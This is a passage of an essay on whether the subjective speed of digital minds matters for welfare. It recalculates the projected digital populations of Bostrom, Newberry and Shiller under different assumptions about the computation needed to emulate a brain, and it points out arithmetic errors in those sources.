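Mogensen is willing to say that felt duration exists, but he denies that it matters in itself for welfare. He discusses a case in which tiny probes record the neural activity of a woman called Simone throughout her life. After her death, engineers simulate that activity several times, once in less than an hour and once over decades. He grants for the sake of argument that every run produces her experiences. Many people conclude that every run contains the same amount of welfare, because Simone couldn't tell them apart.

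Mogensen asks what it means to be unable to tell two experiences apart. The answer depends on which moments of one are compared with which moments of the other. If you match them by the clock, the runs are easy to tell apart. If you match them by subjective time, you assume the disputed point, that subjective time is the right measure. If any one-to-one matching will do, you get an absurd result. A mind with almost no memory could feel a constant pain for one second or for two. Matching each moment t of the shorter pain with moment 2t of the longer one makes the two indistinguishable, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

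A defender might reply that Mogensen's matching doesn't apply to a digital mind, which, unlike the one in this example, runs in a finite number of steps. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, one simulated second has 10,000 steps and two have 20,000, so the steps can't be paired one to one. But if the number of steps measures pain, halving the time step doubles the pain. To avoid that, the defender has to measure the simulated time that the steps represent. That time is continuous, so the matching applies again.

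He also argues that theories of felt duration give no reason to care about it. If time feels slow because your thoughts are fast, it is hard to see why faster thoughts would by themselves make a pain worse. Extra frames might make it worse if each frame were a short burst of pain followed by an unconscious gap, because more bursts would fill more of the gaps. But if bursts last x milliseconds and gaps last y, this could multiply the pain by at most 1 + y/x. If bursts and gaps were equally long, the pain could at most double. For it to become a million times worse, the bursts would have to fill at most a millionth of normal waking life. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

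Schukraft argues, on the other side, that the felt length of a pain may matter in the same way as its felt intensity, which matters whatever the strength of the electric shock that causes it. Mogensen answers in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of his paper. He agrees that if you touch a hot stove, the length of the burning sensation matters and not how long your hand was on the stove, but he points out that a clock can measure how long the sensation lasts. In 2020, Schukraft was 70 per cent confident that animals differ in their rate of subjective experience in ways that matter morally. Mogensen suggests 10 to 30 per cent, mostly because he doubts that such differences matter, and would give much less weight to fast digital minds.

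A reader commenting on the summary raised a difficulty for measuring a digital mind's pain by clock time. Changing a processor's clock speed mainly changes how long it waits before the next signals start, and hardly changes how fast signals move through the circuits. If the waits are like periods of unconsciousness, a slower clock adds gaps to Simone's life without adding any pain, just as a one-hour pause would. Someone who measures welfare by clock time could count only the time when signals are moving, but then Simone's fast and slow runs might contain almost the same amount of pain, even though one took an hour and the other decades.

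## Population and welfare projections built on these figures

If a simulated hour feels like an hour, a forecaster can convert computing power into a number of people. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a civilisation's machines could perform, divides by C, the number needed to run one brain at normal human speed, and takes the result as the number of people those machines could support. Published projections of this kind range from a few million minds in 2050 to 10^58 lives across the reachable universe. C isn't always given, and several of the projections contain arithmetic errors.

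### Lives lost for each second of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked how many lives humanity forgoes by settling space later rather than sooner. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed that it has 10^13 stars. He credited each star with computers that perform 10^42 operations per second, a figure from a manuscript by Robert Bradbury on planet-sized machines. He then divided by 10^17 operations per second for one human brain:

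10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second / 10^17 = 10^38 minds.

If each mind lives for a century at normal speed, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives. Bostrom also gives the loss as about 10^29 lives per second of delay, but dividing 10^38 by the roughly 3.2 × 10^9 seconds in a century gives a figure closer to 3 × 10^28.

The 10^17 figure comes from Bostrom's 1998 paper and a 1999 book by Kurzweil. Bostrom calls it a typical estimate of the brain's "processing power", a measure of what a brain does, and then uses it as the amount of computation needed to simulate one. The table repeats the calculation with other values of C.

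| C (operations per simulated second) | Minds alive at once | Lives lost per second of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15, the brain's tasks | 10^40 | 3 × 10^30 |
| 10^17, as Bostrom assumed | 10^38 | 3 × 10^28 |
| 10^18, spiking network | 10^37 | 3 × 10^27 |
| 10^22, electrophysiology | 10^33 | 3 × 10^23 |
| 10^25, metabolome | 10^30 | 3 × 10^20 |

Bostrom also gives a lower figure for readers who doubt that computers can have minds. If each star supported 10^10 biological people, the supercluster would hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would mean the loss of over 10^13 potential lives. Even at C = 10^25 operations per simulated second, the digital population would be ten million times larger than the biological one, and the two would be equal at C = 10^32. If an emulation had to follow single molecules, at C = 10^43, the same stars would run only 10^12 minds, and a civilisation that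 wanted a large population would do better with biological people.

Bostrom writes that the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge. This is right for his main conclusion, that utilitarians should care more about preventing human extinction than about speeding up technology. Suppose that a settled supercluster would hold v lives per year for a billion years. Raising the chance of settling it by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 10^9 × v lives on average, while settling it a year sooner gains v lives. The extra safety is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years, as Bostrom calculates. C affects only v, which cancels out of this comparison.

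### Why speed drops out of the total

None of these figures depends on how fast the minds run. Suppose that a computer of H operations per second runs n minds, each at s times human speed. Together they need n × s × C operations per second, and the computer can supply H, so

n × s = H / C.

In T years of wall-clock time the minds live through n × s × T years of experience between them, which equals H × T / C. The product H × T is the number of operations that the computer performs, so

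total experienced time = operations / C.

With C = 10^18, the 10^21 FLOP/s machine from the earlier examples could run either one mind at 1,000 times human speed or a million minds at a thousandth of human speed. Either choice yields 1,000 years of experience in total per calendar year, but an 80-year life would take 80,000 calendar years at the slower speed.

Speed therefore determines when a particular life ends and how many people are alive at once, but the number alive can mislead. Suppose computers supply a billion experienced years per calendar year in a world that also has 8 billion biological humans. At normal speed, there are a billion emulated people, 11 per cent of everybody alive. At 1,000 times normal speed, there are a million, about 0.01 per cent. Their share of all experienced time is 11 per cent in both cases, so at the higher speed a census would give a very different impression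 from a sum of welfare by experienced time.

The cancellation is exact only if speed doesn't affect the hardware's efficiency. Very fast minds waste operations waiting for messages, as the larger LineShine runs did, so a given budget yields fewer years for them. Very slow minds need far more memory for the same number of experienced years. If energy were fixed instead of the number of operations, reversible hardware would give slow minds more years.

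### The 10^58 lives in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom enlarged the calculation in 2014 in *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted in the online post *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*. In his scenario, probes travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light reach as many stars as they can before the expansion of the universe carries the rest out of range. Settlers surround each star with a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, which powers computers that use close to the minimum energy thermodynamics allows. Multiplying the computers' combined speed by the time a star shines gives the total number of operations. *Superintelligence 8*, from the reading group on the book, puts the total at about 10^85, enough for 10^58 emulated lives.

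The two totals imply 10^27 operations per life. Bostrom specifies lives of 100 subjective years, or 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so C is about 3 × 10^17, close to the roadmap's printed figure for a spiking network. Using subjective years lets him avoid choosing a speed. The same total number of operations would support 3 × 10^60 lives if C were 10^15, 3 × 10^53 if it were 10^22, and 3 × 10^50 if it were 10^25.

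The passage also includes a biological estimate. It assumes that one star in ten has a habitable planet, and that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years, with lives of a century. That makes 10^16 lives per planet. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) reports Bostrom's total as 10^35, which implies about 10^20 stars. This star count allows a check on the hardware estimate. If 10^20 stars perform 10^85 operations, each performs 10^65, or about 3 × 10^47 per second over a lifetime of ten billion years. For comparison, the Sun's whole output of 4 × 10^26 watts could erase about 10^47 bits per second at the thermodynamic minimum energy per bit for body temperature.

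Each "operation" in the 10^85 figure is roughly one erased bit, but brain estimates count FLOPs, each of which erases several bits. Carlsmith's figure of eight bits per FLOP would reduce the 10^58 lives to about 10^57, a small correction compared with the others. The computing power assumed for one star rose about 300,000-fold between the 2003 paper and the book, far more than the change in C.

The physical assumptions could change the total even more. Bostrom notes that a civilisation could perform more operations by computing reversibly, or by waiting until the universe is colder, when erasing a bit takes less energy. A commenter on the online post claims that waiting could multiply the total by 10^30. If that is even roughly right, the effect is larger than the 10^10-fold difference between C = 10^15 and C = 10^25.

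### Counting lives in watts

Newberry calculated the expected number of future lives by multiplying the number in each possible future by that future's probability, then summing the results. The central estimate is 10^30 lives, compared with about 100 billion people who have lived so far. Biological people who never leave Earth account for at least 100 trillion, assuming 11 billion lives per century for a million years.

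Newberry estimates the population of digital people from energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, and Newberry assumes that a computer could support a digital person on roughly the same power. Dividing the available watts by 20 then gives a population without an operation count. But the power a mind needs is C divided by the hardware's operations per joule, so assuming 20 watts also assumes a value for that ratio.

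The next table shows what the values of C imply, assuming hardware that performs 10^12 FLOP per joule, which is Sharma's example, and a power supply of 1,730 terawatts, about 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The last column gives the minimum power an ordinary computer that erases eight bits per FLOP would need at body temperature.

| C | Power per mind at 10^12 FLOP per joule | Minds on 1,730 terawatts | Least possible power per mind |
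|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 kilowatt | 1.7 trillion | 0.00002 watts |
| 10^18 | 1 megawatt | 1.7 billion | 0.02 watts |
| 10^22 | 10 gigawatts | 170,000 | 240 watts |
| 10^25 | 10 terawatts | 170 | 240 kilowatts |

If C is 10^15, future hardware might need less than 20 watts, but if C is 10^22, no ordinary computer at that temperature could run on 20 watts, however well designed.

Newberry's estimate for Earth is 140 trillion digital people. The main text divides 1 per cent of 1,730 terawatts by 20 watts per person, which would give under a trillion. A footnote divides 1 per cent of 170,000 terawatts by 12 watts per person, which gives 140 trillion. The main text seems to have applied the 1 per cent twice.

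A larger error affects the biological figures. Newberry estimates that the Solar System could support 2 × 10^19 biological people and multiplies by the number of stars in the Milky Way, at least 10^11. The product is 2 × 10^30, but the paper gives 10^25 and uses that figure in the estimate for the universe. As a result, the ratio of digital to biological people rises from 10,000 to one in the rows for Earth and the Solar System to a billion to one in the rows for the galaxy and beyond. With the correct product, the ratio is about 10,000 to one throughout. Newberry also uses a billion for the relative efficiency of digital lives in the example of a sceptical reader, and that figure may come from the uncorrected rows.

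This sceptic assumes that humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further, and that it would devote a trillionth of its resources to digital people. Newberry reports an expected future of 10^28 lives on these assumptions. But the paper's figure for a settled Solar System is 10^27 biological lives, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling it gives an expected 10^23, and digital people add only a thousandth more. The model draws its inputs at random from ranges, so its average can exceed the product of the central values, but that seems unlikely to explain a 100,000-fold gap. Whichever total is right, it barely depends on C.

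The central estimate of 10^30 lives looks too low on the paper's own assumptions. Newberry's table has 10^36 biological lives in a settled Milky Way, so even a one-in-a-million chance of settling it gives 10^30 expected lives. Newberry argues that it would be overconfident to treat that chance as negligible. A 1 per cent chance would give 10^34 expected lives, without counting digital people.

### Digital minds by 2050

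In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) predicts how many digital minds there will be over the next few decades. Shiller counts AI systems that show enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, learning, and general intelligence. Few of them, if any, would be emulations, and Shiller leaves open whether any would be conscious.

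Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. The first adds up likely uses, such as virtual friends, tutors and researchers, and gives a median of 1.3 billion minds in 2050. The second divides the world's AI computing power by the amount one mind needs. In the "moderate" scenario, the world's AI chips can perform 3.25 × 10^25 FLOP/s in 2050, and 0.01 per cent of this goes to digital minds.

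| FLOP/s for one mind | Basis of the figure | Digital minds in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^12 | Llama-2 7B, a small language model, processing 100 word-pieces per second | 2.3 billion |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's estimate for the brain's tasks | 3.25 million |
| 10^18 | the roadmap's printed figure for a spiking network | 3,250 |
| 10^22 | the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology | one, at a third of normal speed |

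Shiller calculates the rows for both Llama-2 7B and 10^15 but uses Llama-2 7B for the headline results, which makes them about 700 times higher than they would be with 10^15. The choice makes sense for AI systems that never imitate neurons. Shiller describes 10^15 as the computation needed to match the brain's competence "in a brain-like way", whereas Carlsmith's estimate allows any method of matching it.

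Some of the benchmarks contain errors. Shiller counts two operations per model parameter for each token, which gives 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s for Llama-3 405B, not the printed 8 × 10^14. The figure for a mouse brain is 10^12 in the text but 7 × 10^13 in the table. A worked example divides 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s by 10^18 and gives the result as two thousand minds instead of twenty thousand. None of these errors affects the headline numbers.

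Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds, because people will want fewer than the chips could run. That holds for minds the size of a small language model. If all 1.3 billion minds in the median forecast were active for six hours per week, the figure Shiller assigns to virtual friends, about 48 million would be active at any moment. At 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, they would need about two millionths of the world's computing capacity in the moderate scenario. If they were emulations running at 10^18 FLOP/s each, they would need one and a half times the world's capacity in that scenario.

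### What happens when a forecaster averages

Since nobody knows C, a forecaster might weight several guesses and average the results. Suppose they consider 10^15, 10^18 and 10^22 equally likely. With Bostrom's stars, these guesses give 10^40, 10^37 and 10^33 minds. The average is 3.3 × 10^39, about 330 times the population at 10^18. The lowest guess accounts for 99.9 per cent of the average, and replacing 10^22 with 10^43 would barely change it.

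If the same forecaster averages the costs first, the result is 3.3 × 10^21 operations per simulated second and a population of 3 × 10^33, which is a million times smaller even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same. The average of 1/C is never smaller than 1 divided by the average of C, and the gap is very large when the guesses are this far apart. The average population is the right figure for the expected number of lives, but it is a poor guide to what will probably happen.

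The lowest estimate of C raises the average projected population substantially even if the forecaster thinks it unlikely. If the forecaster gives 10^15 a 1 per cent chance and splits the rest equally between the other two estimates, the average is still about ten times the population at C = 10^18.

The three guesses also estimate different things. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is a guess at the computing power needed to match the brain's performance on tasks. A forecaster who uses it to count emulated people should weight it by the chance that it is enough to reproduce a mind, which may be far lower than the chance that it is enough for the tasks.

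Welfare forecasts also have to allow for the possibility that emulations feel nothing. *P zombie universe another x risk*, a forum post, considers a future in which digital minds seem happy but only biological life has conscious experience. Digital minds in that future would add to the population but not to welfare. If there is a 90 per cent chance that emulations feel nothing, whatever their level of detail, expected welfare falls to a tenth, and the average in the example is still 33 times the middle value.

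More plausibly, the chance of experience depends on the level of emulation. Suppose it is 1 per cent for programs that need 10^15 FLOPS, 50 per cent for spiking emulations at 10^18 and 90 per cent for programs at 10^22. The expected number of conscious minds is then 3.5 × 10^37, and 95 per cent of it still comes from the 10^15 programs. They would contribute less than the spiking emulations only if they were less than a thousandth as likely to be conscious.

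*Digital minds are most of what matters*, another forum post, argues that even people who think digital minds are improbable should accept that "all other welfare is a rounding error" compared with the expected welfare of digital minds. Multiplying a small chance by an astronomical population gives that result. But if there is a 60 per cent chance that digital minds feel nothing, the most likely amount of digital welfare is zero, and so is the median. Whether to act on the average or the most likely outcome is a question about decision-making under uncertainty, and a better estimate of C would not settle it.

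Shiller's use-based forecast shows the same effect, though it includes no emulations. The mean for 2050 is 12 billion minds, nine times the median, and the mean for 2030 is 55 times the median. Virtual friends and other social AIs make up most of the median, while researchers, employees and the inhabitants of simulated worlds make up most of the mean, because they might exist in huge numbers or hardly at all.

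### From experienced years to welfare

Converting a population into an amount of welfare requires adding up the value of many people's lives. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's Principle of Subjective Rate of Time covers part of this step by measuring duration in subjective time. It doesn't imply that the welfare of different people can be added together, or that a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their first.

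In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds might gain more welfare than humans can. Biology limits how long people live, how much joy they feel and how much they benefit from extra resources, and these limits may be looser for machines. For example, a mind that lives through 1,000 years in one calendar year has time for 1,000 years of enjoyment. However, a fast mind gets no more enjoyment per operation than a slow one, so speed doesn't change the total welfare from a given amount of computation. A fast mind has an advantage only when welfare is compared per person, as when a government asks how much each citizen would gain from one more year of support. A greater capacity for joy, by contrast, could raise the welfare that each operation produces.

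Shiller weights each kind of mind in proportion to its number, its active hours per year and a "mindedness" score based on the five traits. Virtual researchers score 0.36 and live through ten subjective years per year, while virtual friends score 0.87 and are active for six hours per week. One researcher therefore counts as much as about 116 friends, or about 12 without the tenfold speed.

The choice of clock would matter even more to someone who agrees with Mogensen. If welfare depends on clock time, speed no longer cancels, because the total depends on how many minds are running and for how long. On the 10^21 FLOP/s machine with C = 10^18, a year of one mind at 1,000 times human speed counts as one year of welfare, and a year of a million minds at a thousandth of human speed counts as a million. An administrator maximizing happiness would slow everybody down until memory became the main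 expense. Many people would find that absurd, but counting subjective time implies that speeding up a computer a thousandfold multiplies the happiness on it by a thousand, which is no less absurd.

Bostrom sets two conditions for his 2003 argument. The value of one person's welfare must not shrink because many other people are happy, and future welfare must not count for less because it is distant. He thinks the conclusion survives if only a significant part of what matters meets these conditions. A view that meets neither can give very different results. If value grew with the logarithm of the number of lives, 10^40 lives would be worth only a third more than 10^30, and the uncertainty about C would hardly matter. But 10^38 lives would also be worth less than four times as much as 10^10, so the stakes would no longer be astronomical.

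Bostrom also considers a "person-affecting" view, on which people have obligations only to those who exist or will exist anyway, so a life that never begins is no loss. Extinction would cut about 40 years from each of the six billion lives of 2003, a loss of 2.4 × 10^11 years that does not depend on C. Bostrom adds that people already alive might survive long enough to benefit from space settlement and live for billions of subjective years.

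Speed matters again here because the number of people is fixed. Shared equally, the supercluster's computers would give each of six billion people about 1.7 × 10^45 operations per second. Even at C = 10^25, that would be enough for a speedup of 10^20, which no brain-sized machine could reach. Signal delays between the processors simulating different parts of the brain would limit each person to perhaps a million times human speed, so nearly all the operations would go unused.

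A commenter on the online post objects to measuring a future of digital minds in human lives. Such minds might be nearly immortal, easy to copy and capable of much stronger feelings than ours, or they might live in swarms in which no individual has a clear identity or welfare of its own. The commenter argues that the unit makes something we know very little about look quantitative. Newberry accepts the unit, explicitly assuming that "human-life-equivalents" will still mean something morally over billions of years. The problem is smaller for emulations, which start out as copies of human beings, than for the other digital minds these estimates include.

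### When digital welfare would overtake human welfare

In the question that Shiller quotes from Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad's 2025 survey, *Futures with Digital Minds*, experts estimate how many years after the first digital mind "the collective welfare capacity of all digital minds together (at a given time)" will match that of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. The survey's definition of a digital mind requires phenomenal experience, so systems that feel nothing don't count. Because the question is about capacity rather than actual welfare, a mind that could be very happy counts in full even while it is bored or miserable.

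Shiller's compute forecasts can show how such dates depend on C. The table uses the moderate scenario and assumes that digital minds get 0.1 per cent of all computing power and that each has the same welfare capacity as a human.

| Humans matched | At 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per mind | At 10^15 | At 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | by 2030 | by 2030 | 2030 to 2035 |
| 1 million | by 2030 | 2030 to 2035 | not by 2050 |
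| 1 billion | 2030 to 2035 | not by 2050 | not by 2050 |
| 1 trillion | not by 2050 | not by 2050 | not by 2050 |

If computing power kept doubling, a higher C would only postpone these dates. Shiller cites an estimate by Epoch, an organisation that tracks AI trends, that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips doubles every ten months. At that pace, raising C from 10^15 to 10^18 delays each date by about eight years, and raising it to 10^22 by about 19. In Shiller's scenarios, however, growth levels off before 2050, so with a higher C some dates may never be reached.

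The next table shows how high C could be before each of several projections fails, assuming computers run at their full rated speed.

| Claim | Highest C at which it holds |
|---|---|
| One percentage point less risk of extinction is worth a delay of 10 million years | any value |
| Computers around the stars could support more lives than Bostrom's 10^35 biological ones | 3 × 10^40 |
| The supercluster could hold more digital than biological people | 10^32 |
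| Digital minds match 8 billion humans by 2050 if they use every AI chip in Shiller's "highly optimistic" scenario | 4 × 10^17 |
| The same, in the moderate scenario | 4 × 10^15 |
| The same, with 0.1 per cent of the chips in the moderate scenario | 4 × 10^12 |

The first three claims hold at every level of detail that the workshop participants favoured. They still depend on the aggregation premise, and the claims about digital people also assume that emulations have experiences. The claims about 2050 fail for emulations at the roadmap's spiking level, even using its printed figure of 10^18 and assuming every chip runs at peak speed. The brain simulations on Fugaku and LineShine reached only one or two per cent of their machines' rated speeds, which would lower each limit for 2050 by a further factor of 50 to 100.
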